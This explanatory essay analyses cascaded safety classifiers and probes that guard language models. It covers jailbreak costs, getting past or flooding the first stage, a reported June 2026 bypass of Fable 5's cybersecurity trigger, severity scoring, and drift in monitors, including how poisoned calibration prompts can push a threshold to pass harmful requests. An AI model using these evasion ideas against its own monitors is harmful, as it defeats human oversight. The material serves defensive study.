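Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal classifier when costs have a simple structure, but proved that the problem is intractable for costs in general unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal classifier, meaning one better than any close alternative, unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same. Designers of real triggers therefore have to rely on approximations.

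A useful rule of thumb is to judge people by things that are hard for them to change. Hardt and colleagues tested this on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to malicious software defeats its purpose. A classifier that accounted for how hard such changes are did better than a standard one, even when spammers gamed it only a little and the researchers had estimated the difficulty badly. The same reasoning favours classifiers that read a language model's reply along with the prompt. An attacker can phrase a question in many ways, but the answer is useless to them unless it contains the dangerous information.

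### The price of a bypass

In the model, people pay for each change separately. With language models, attackers spend most of the money on finding a method that works, which they can then reuse or share. If a method costs $1,000 to find and is used for 5,000 requests, that comes to 20 cents per request. A universal jailbreak is therefore much more dangerous than one that works for a single question, even if both took the same effort to find.

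For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed at a cost of under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

"Held" means that these testers did not succeed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in April the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to Anthropic's documentation of Fable 5, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with that model within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. Few attackers have the institute's skill, so most will need more time or effort.

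### Getting past the first stage

In a cascade, the second stage runs only on exchanges that the first stage flags, so an attacker who gets past the first stage avoids both. Suppose attackers study the trigger in the million-exchange example and reduce its recall from 95% to 40%. The cascade then catches 36 of the 100 harmful exchanges instead of 85.5.

A cascade can even be easier to fool than its parts. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers that come with certificates. A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every input within a certain distance of the current one. Because a classifier can't certify every input, engineers had put several in sequence. The cascade returns the answer of the first classifier that can certify its own, and passes on that classifier's certificate as the cascade's.

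The cascade's certificate can be false even if every individual certificate is correct. Suppose inputs lie on a line and certificates cover changes of up to 1. Classifier A calls everything above 0 harmful, so it can certify "harmful" only above 1. Classifier B calls everything below 3 harmless, so it can certify "harmless" only below 2.

At 1.2, A certifies its answer and the cascade returns "harmful". At 0.8, A is too close to its own boundary to certify anything, so the cascade uses B and returns "harmless" with a certificate. The two inputs are only 0.4 apart and each classifier gives the same answer at both, yet the cascade's answer changes. This can happen because the certificates cover each classifier's answer but not the choice of which classifier to use.

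Mangal and colleagues also found the gap in real cascades. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, they could change the answer for up to 88% of the images that the cascade had classified correctly and supposedly certified. One cascade was supposedly certified as accurate on 97% of the test images, but its accuracy fell to 11% under attack. The cascades were almost always less robust than their best single classifier.

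A weighted vote among the classifiers keeps the guarantee, but it requires running all of them on every input, which uses the computation that a trigger is meant to save. The triggers in front of language models have no certificates, but the result still matters for them because it means that a company can't establish how a cascade resists attack by testing its stages separately.

### Forced firings and overload

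An attacker who can't keep a trigger from firing may try to make it fire so often that the second stage can't keep up. In the million-exchange example, the trigger escalates 50,090 exchanges. Suppose the million exchanges are one day's traffic and the second stage can process 60,000 a day. If an attacker adds 50,000 harmless requests that all fire the trigger, traffic grows by only 5%, but escalations nearly double to 100,090, which is more than the second stage can process.

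If the system lets the excess through unchecked, the second stage checks only a random 60% of the escalated exchanges, and the cascade catches about 51 harmful ones instead of 85.5. If the system refuses the excess, it turns away about 20,000 harmless exchanges from ordinary users. The company can avoid both outcomes by buying more capacity, but each second-stage run uses 100 times as much compute as a trigger run, so 5% more traffic raises total compute by 84%.

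Adding reviewers is harder than adding computers. The same cascade flags about 586 exchanges a day. If ten reviewers can read a total of 600 a day and an attacker causes another 600 flags a day, the backlog grows by about 586 cases daily. After a week it reaches roughly 4,100, and a new case waits almost seven days if the reviewers read the oldest first.

A trigger can escalate a large number of cases even when nobody is attacking it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a September 2026 search of Anthropic's records for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests. A simple scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs such as public web addresses and escalated 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, human review would have taken about 85 working years.

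Limiting how many escalations one account can cause makes flooding harder. Sorting the queue by how serious each case looks also helps, because an attacker then has to imitate serious cases rather than just trip the trigger. However, the sorter is another classifier that people can try to manipulate.

### The bypass of June 2026

A report about how to avoid setting off Fable 5's cybersecurity trigger led the US government to impose export controls on the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. According to CNAS, the government issued the order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access. Anthropic then suspended the model for everyone.

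People disagreed about how serious this was. Amazon was mainly concerned about the demonstrations, known as proofs of concept, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams use the same kind of code to understand and repair flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and found the bypass easy to carry out, but thought that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk (Kahn, Fortune, 2026). Techzine reported that she denied it was a jailbreak, and that more than a hundred security experts had called on the government to lift the controls. The administration said that the report came from a highly credible partner.

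Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because the same method might have drawn something more dangerous from Fable if used on a harder target. Anthropic says the method exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

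The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it does not show how well the classifier resists new ones.

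Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the new classifier flags. If the bypass gave attackers almost nothing, even a small increase is hard to justify on security grounds alone, though Anthropic may have had to accept it to get the model back. In July, Moussouris published a post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

### Scoring how serious a bypass is

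The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge the report. Software security uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic has drafted an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. This Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

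Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

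The sum of the scores determines the initial level. Assessors can raise it, for example if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, Amazon's bypass would presumably score very low, given what the weaker models could do.

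The moving baseline makes sense for measuring added risk, but it means that poor safeguards anywhere in the industry can make everyone else's failures look less serious. If one company's strong model is easy to jailbreak, attackers already have its abilities, so bypassing another company's safeguards adds less risk and scores lower.

CNAS proposed a different set of criteria four days before Anthropic first outlined its own.

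| Question | Anthropic's criterion | CNAS's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the attacker gets? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work for? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | None |
| Does it work in long, autonomous tasks? | None | Depth |

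The more important difference is that CNAS wants government agencies themselves to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and assess it.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls Anthropic's criteria a solid foundation but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. Organisations used CVSS severity scores to decide which software flaws to fix first, although the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does. Research found that choosing flaws by severity score alone was no better than choosing at random, and the US cybersecurity agency has dropped the practice for federal systems. Anthropic's scale has a similar gap, since a jailbreak gets the same score whether the model is a customer-service chatbot or controls a company's servers.

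Resilient Cyber also objects that companies would maintain the scale by which others judge their products, and warns that each company may end up with its own scale. It would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, maintain the scale. Resilient Cyber's author helped found OWASP's rival scoring project, which is a reason to discount this suggestion, but not the objection.

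AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* credits Anthropic with a fairly open programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers warn other companies. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity, so someone who finds a way to get help with biological weapons has no equivalent way to report it.

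*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared industry scale would reduce the risk of rival scales, but the companies being rated would control it.

### Remedies and their limits

Anthropic has argued that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it aims to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive. Resilient Cyber reports a stronger claim by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, who published a proof in June that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible harmful prompt. Such a proof shows that a bypass exists but not how hard it is to find, so it is more useful to compare remedies by how much harder they make finding one.

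A wider safety margin forces attackers to change their requests more. In the example with scores, each 0.1 of extra margin adds 0.4 to the effort an attacker needs, and honest users near the threshold need more effort too. A request that looks clearly harmless still passes.

Tracking how often each account sets off the trigger makes it harder to search for a bypass. If an attacker needs 500 failed attempts and the company closes an account after five firings, the search takes 100 accounts. But once the attacker has a technique that stops the trigger from firing, the company has no new firings to count.

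Companies can also limit what attackers learn from each attempt. They can tell users that a fallback has happened without revealing the score, or wait before acting against an account so that the owner can't tell which request caused it. This slows attackers down, but Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust defence, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a lot from a classifier's decisions.

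Random escalation addresses the weakness specific to cascades by sending some exchanges to the second stage even when the trigger does not fire. Suppose the system in the million-exchange example escalates a random 1% of these exchanges. That adds about 9,500 runs and raises the compute per exchange from 6 units to 7. If the second stage catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it sees, an attacker who has learned to avoid the trigger has a 0.9% chance of detection per request. An attacker who needs only one answer will almost always escape detection, but one who sends 200 requests has an 84% chance of being caught at least once.

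*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that research on the subject has neglected this risk of an audit as a lever. Whether it deters anyone depends on the penalty. With a 0.9% chance of detection, a rational attacker stops only if the penalty is more than 111 times the gain. Losing an account that takes ten minutes to replace is unlikely to be enough. Random checks also don't help if the technique fools both stages.

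Anthropic now also checks every conversation, whether or not a trigger has fired. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how the system adds a short instruction after each reply for Claude to assess how safe the conversation was and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

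The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, so it leaves out any misuse that classifier also missed. The assessment also comes after the reply, so it can expose a campaign or lead to a ban but can't take back an answer. The model that judges the conversation has also read everything the attacker wrote, which may affect its judgement.

Fast retraining limits how long a known technique stays useful. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train and release the new classifier in June, and has since promised to begin preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them. But retraining starts only after someone has found a technique and either reported it or used it carelessly enough for the company to notice. A rushed patch is also likely to block too much, as the June classifier did. If a company adds such patches faster than it refines them, false positives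 accumulate and people with legitimate work gradually lose access to the model.

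## How triggers lose accuracy over time and how to notice

A trigger can also lose accuracy when nobody is trying to fool it, because something has changed since its designers chose the threshold. Engineers call this drift. It can go unnoticed for months because usually nobody examines the cases a trigger misses.

### Four things that can change

A trigger can lose accuracy when its inputs change. If a hospital buys a laboratory instrument that gives slightly different readings, a program that predicts illness from those readings may become less accurate. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* calls this dataset drift. Users of a language model might similarly start pasting in whole code repositories where they used to type a question.

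The base rate can change even if each input looks the same as before. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) cites a finding that attacks on a software flaw can become up to 100,000 times as common once the flaw is public. Suppose a trigger with 90% recall normally receives 10 such attacks a day and misses one. If attacks rise to 10,000 a day and recall stays the same, it misses 1,000. Its precision also improves, so the trigger looks better to anyone who checks only its firings.

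People can change what they want the trigger to detect. Anthropic did this when it rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier in August. Llama Guard, a family of classifiers for harmful text, has changed its list of hazards between releases, so a score from one release may mean something different in the next. In medicine, new treatment guidelines can change outcomes for patients with the same readings.

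Finally, the gated component can change. This mainly affects probes, because a probe reads the activations of one model. If the company retrains that model, the probe applies its old weights to activations that may now mean something else. A classifier that reads only the user's text doesn't have this problem.

### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their Gemini probes on short prompts and set every threshold without using long ones. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, which they made by placing a request before, after or between large amounts of code.

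| How the probe combines its token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 maximums | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten tokens (the selected probe) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
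| Learned weighted average, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The plain average fails because harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones. Suppose ten tokens in a harmful request have a logit of 5, all other tokens have a logit of −2, and the trigger fires when the average is above 0. In a 20-token prompt, the average is 1.5 and the trigger fires. In a 1,000-token prompt, the average is −1.93, almost the same as the −2 of a harmless prompt.

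Taking the maximum causes the opposite problem. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens fires the trigger about 0.1% of the time. For a million independent tokens, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Adding text can never lower a prompt's maximum probe score, so a threshold that suits short prompts is too low for long ones. If tokens were independent, a probe that flags only 1% of harmless million-token prompts could wrongly flag only about one token in 100 million. Real tokens aren't independent, so the true figure will differ.

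The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time, so one stray token has less effect and distant harmless text can't dilute a harmful passage. The automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, tried about 2,500 designs. Both the selected probe and the one from the search were trained only on short prompts.

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. A company that has to train a new probe for every model has good reason to prefer the redesigned probes.

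The new designs solve only the problem their designers knew about. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. A small language model isn't guaranteed to do better than the probe, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks and 11% of the short ones.

### Attacks of a new kind

Inputs can also change because attackers invent new attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested this with triggers that screen requests to websites and escalate suspicious ones for a closer check. They removed one family of attacks at a time from the data used to train the triggers and set their thresholds, then tested the triggers on that family. Each trigger was allowed to escalate 5% of harmless traffic.

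Detection fell most for path traversal attacks, in which a request tries to reach files outside the website's folders. ModernBERT, a small language model trained as a classifier, escalated 99.8% of these attacks when its training data included other path traversal attacks, but only 55% when it did not. A simpler classifier based on short strings of characters fell from 97% to 2%.

A test on familiar attacks would not have revealed the problem, because ModernBERT still escalated at least 98% of those. Across ten training runs, it gave between 37% and 60% of the unfamiliar traversal attacks less than a 5% probability of being an attack, so a cascade that escalates only uncertain cases would have missed them.

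The researchers also tested cheap first stages in front of Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. Each first stage passed the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev, which decided what to escalate.

| First stage | Unfamiliar path traversal escalated by the whole cascade |
|---|---|
| None (Jev checks everything) | 99% |
| Hand-written rules | 97% |
| ModernBERT | 79% |
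| Character-based classifier | 19% |

When the character-based classifier ran first, most of the attacks never reached the model that would have detected them. When the hand-written rules ran first, the cascade escalated at least 89% of the attacks in every family. But it escalated only 73% of exploits for flaws from 2025 and 2026, compared with 98% for Jev alone. It did worst on attacks that bypass a login, because the rules gave most of them a score of zero, the same as ordinary traffic.

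Rules can also block a new attack by luck. A version of the rules from June 2021, six months before the Log4Shell flaw became public, blocked every Log4Shell test attack in a request's parameters because a more general rule happened to match. That version blocked 2% of the same attacks when the researchers moved them to the request's headers, which the general rule doesn't read.

Jev's results may be too favourable, because these attack families are public and may be in its training data, which its maker has not disclosed. Jev did escalate all nine exploits published after its release, but that is a small sample.

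Retraining on recent attacks can look more successful than it is if the test omits harmless requests in the same format as the attacks. After training on older exploits, the character-based classifier escalated 94% of the recent ones, up from 34%, but it also escalated 52% of harmless requests with the same format. It had partly learned what requests from a security scanner look like.

### When the guarded model changes

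Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, then altered the models while keeping the probes fixed. Compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. Further training with a common lightweight method caused a drop of that size in 43% of tests, and in 54% when combined with compression. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports a loss of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 after a small model received extra training in refusing requests.

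When Duan retrained the probes on the altered models, they recovered most of their lost performance. The models therefore still contained the information, but the old probes read it incorrectly.

A company that checks only AUROC can miss a serious failure, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores and not on the threshold. Suppose harmful requests have logits from 2 to 4, harmless ones have logits from −4 to −2, and the trigger fires above 1. If an update lowers every logit by 4, the trigger never fires, but AUROC remains perfect because the harmful requests still score higher than the harmless ones.

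*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports less extreme versions of this in real models. Shire and Kim set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model it read with a later version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

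| Change to the model | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, from raw model to assistant | 1.0% to 15.1% | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B assistant, from version 0.1 to 0.2 | Fell to about a twentieth | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

Recall also rose in all ten cases with more false positives, so the update would have annoyed users without letting more harm through. Eight of the ten came from a group made up mostly of raw models turned into assistants, which is a bigger change than a typical product update. The loss of recall is more worrying because it came from an ordinary new version of an assistant.

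A company can correct the false-positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the rate returned to within about 2% of its target. The correction doesn't always restore recall, which was 35% afterward for the first model in the table, below the original 40%.

The stored prompts also need protection. When the researchers replaced ten of the 1,000 with harmful prompts that scored very high, the new threshold let through more than 98% of harmful requests. The threshold is set so that 1% of the stored prompts fire the trigger, and the ten harmful prompts made up that entire 1%.

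Adjusting the threshold so that the trigger always fires on the same share of live traffic is riskier still. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5%, this method reduced recall to between 21% and 32%. Because the number of firings was fixed, the extra harmful prompts pushed the threshold up, which means such a trigger catches the smallest share of attacks during a surge.

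### What the firing rate hides

The firing rate is easy to monitor because it requires no labels, and a large change in it can reveal a problem. In the second Mistral update, false positives almost disappeared, so a company watching the firing rate would have noticed that something was wrong.

But recall can fall sharply while the firing rate barely changes. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the trigger fires 50,090 times, and only 95 of those firings are correct. If its recall falls from 95% to 40%, it fires 50,035 times. That is 55 fewer, but chance alone would typically move the count by about 200.

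A change in the firing rate can also have several explanations. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The alert may have become less accurate on patients with a new disease, but hospitals had also cancelled routine surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the alert counts can't show how much each explanation contributed.

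### Labels from firings alone

Reviewers usually label only the cases that set off the trigger, because those are the ones they receive. A company can calculate the trigger's precision from these labels, but not how many cases it missed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that at two US emergency departments, 2,253 of the 7,183 visits with an alert involved sepsis, as did 3,180 of the 138,702 visits without one. The alerts therefore missed 59% of sepsis cases. The researchers could count these misses because medical records show who developed sepsis with or without an alert, whereas records of conversations with a language model don't show who later misused an answer.

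Checking a few cases where the trigger didn't fire helps, but reviewers tend to choose cases that already look suspicious, and even a fair sample can mislead if the analysis ignores how small the sample was. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented cancer screening programme for 500 people.

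| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. If the people in each group who weren't biopsied have cancer at the same rate as those who were, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer. Recall is then 67 out of 117, or 57%.

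The correction depends heavily on a few cases. If the biopsies had found two cancers among the normal scans instead of five, the corrected recall would have been 77%. If they had found none, it would have been 100%. Recall estimates for a good trigger have the same problem, because reviewers find so few misses that one more or one fewer changes the estimate considerably.

If a company retrains its trigger only on reviewed firings, the new training data contains none of the harmful cases that the old version missed, so the new version may well miss similar cases.

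### Random samples of what did not fire

To estimate a trigger's misses fairly, reviewers need a random sample of the cases where it did not fire. Suppose they check 3,000 of these and find nothing harmful. If a share p of all such cases were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the share is no higher than about 0.1%.

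A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 harmful cases among a million silent ones. In the example of a million exchanges, only 100 are harmful. Even if the trigger stopped working and missed all of them, a random sample of 3,000 would contain no harmful exchange 74% of the time. To show with the same confidence that no more than ten in a million get through, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 and find none harmful.

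Reviewers can use their time better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 50,000 silent exchanges scored just below the threshold and 900,000 scored much lower. Reviewers check one in 50 of the higher-scoring group and one in 450 of the rest, again reading 3,000 exchanges in total. If they find two harmful exchanges in the higher-scoring group, they estimate that it contains about 100.

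This gives an earlier warning if the scores of harmful exchanges are drifting downward. It does little to catch an attack that the trigger scores as clearly harmless. Even if none of the 2,000 lower-scoring exchanges turned out to be harmful, there could still be up to about 1,350 harmful ones among those not checked.

### How particle colliders check their triggers

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have built such samples into their experiments. The collider's beams cross about 40 million times a second, and triggers decide which collisions to record. Data from a rejected collision is lost, even if the collision was interesting.

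Some triggers therefore fire regardless of what happened in the collision. *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) describes random triggers that can select any crossing of the beams, which gives physicists an unbiased sample. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance* (2024) describes another kind, which fires one turn of the ring after a different trigger fires. Whether it fires doesn't depend on the new collision, but it samples busier parts of the beam more often, in proportion to how many collisions they produce. The experiment keeps about ten of these events a second.

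Physicists also run triggers with low thresholds but keep only a fixed fraction of the firings, a practice called prescaling. If they keep one firing in 1,000, they count each one they keep as 1,000 in the analysis. They can use these samples to measure the recall of a stricter trigger. If 500 collisions in the sample should have fired the stricter trigger and 490 did, its recall is about 98%.

*Measurement of multijet azimuthal correlations and determination of the strong coupling* (2024) uses a series of such triggers for jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. The physicists measured each trigger's recall with a looser trigger, and used the one being tested only where its recall was above 99.5%. The loosest trigger had no looser one to measure it with, so they checked it with collisions that produced pairs of jets.

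Developers of a safeguard could copy most of this by running a more sensitive classifier on a random share of traffic. They would still need human review or another independent check to catch what that classifier misses. Physicists also have the advantage of being able to define precisely which jets should fire a trigger, while reviewers may disagree about whether a question is harmful.

Some collider methods suit a safeguard less well. *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026) tests a system that adjusts thresholds in real time, partly to keep the recording rate stable. This makes sense for an experiment with limited storage, but a safeguard that raised its threshold whenever it fired more often would become more permissive during an attack.

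### Detecting a change in a rate

Once a company measures something regularly, it has to decide when a change is more than chance. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would not stand out on any single day. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, give its two formulas:

S_high(i) = max(0, S_high(i − 1) + x_i − μ − K)

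S_low(i) = max(0, S_low(i − 1) + μ − K − x_i)

Here x_i is the measurement on day i, μ is its normal average and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. S_high adds up increases and S_low adds up decreases. An alarm goes off when either total exceeds a limit, H. K is often half the change the company wants to detect, and H is often four or five times the normal standard deviation.

Suppose a trigger normally fires on 5% of traffic, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points from day to day. The company sets K to 0.1 and H to 0.8. A rate of 5.3% would look normal on a single day, but if the rate stays there, S_high grows by 0.2 a day and exceeds H on the fifth day.

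Raising the limit, H, reduces false alarms but delays detection. Prathapan and colleagues simulated a clinic that begins to filter its mammograms before a cancer-detection program reads them, which changed how often the program correctly cleared healthy patients. With H at four standard deviations, the chart detected the change after 3.1 days on average and raised a false alarm about every 285 days. With H at five, detection took 4.1 days and false alarms came about every 990 days. In another simulation, where the change was smaller relative to normal variation, detection took 26 days or more.

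The researchers monitored healthy patients because there were too few cancers for a reliable daily figure. Triggers for rare harms are also limited by a lack of known harmful cases. A CUSUM chart can reveal a change in false positives within days, but it can't make up for that lack.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used CUSUM to track how often two commercial programs reported findings on chest X-rays. They first adjusted for patients' age and sex, so that a week with more elderly patients would not look like drift. The rates were mostly stable. They did not test whether the programs' findings were correct, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring software.

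It did show that human checkers can change too. At one of two hospital sites, reviewers accepted the programs' results more often as the months passed. The researchers suggest that the reviewers had begun to rely on the programs too much. In a cascade with a human second stage, this would make the trigger's precision appear to rise.

### Testing before and after an update

Before replacing a trigger, a company can run the new version on live traffic without acting on its output, which is called shadow deployment. Anthropic did something similar when it ran its probe cascade alongside live traffic for a month.

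A shadow test saves reviewers work because they need to label only the cases on which the old and new versions disagree. Suppose the versions disagree on 2,000 of a million exchanges, and reviewers find 12 harmful exchanges that only the old version caught and three that only the new one caught. The new version therefore catches nine fewer, however many both catch. The comparison can't reveal harmful exchanges that both versions miss, so it doesn't replace random samples.

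A trigger needs retesting when the guarded model changes, even if the trigger itself stays the same. Duan recommends checking probes after any further training of the model. Shire and Kim's results show that this check has to use the trigger's actual threshold. Their simplest method counts how many stored harmless prompts fire the trigger before and after the update. It detected about 94% of cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while an AUROC-based check detected 2%.

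The company can't detect a change in recall using harmless prompts alone, so it also needs labelled harmful ones, including long inputs and examples of every kind of harm. Shire and Kim showed that an overall figure can miss a failure in one category. They simulated an attacker who controls the update and tries to hide one category of harmful requests from the probe. For one of the three categories they targeted, this worked in three of five attempts, and neither the AUROC check nor a check on harmless prompts detected it. A small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed all three successful attempts, although the simulated attacker had not tried to evade that test.

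The company should add to these test prompts regularly, because an old set won't include newer attacks. It should also keep some of them secret, because training the model or the trigger on them would make the test useless.
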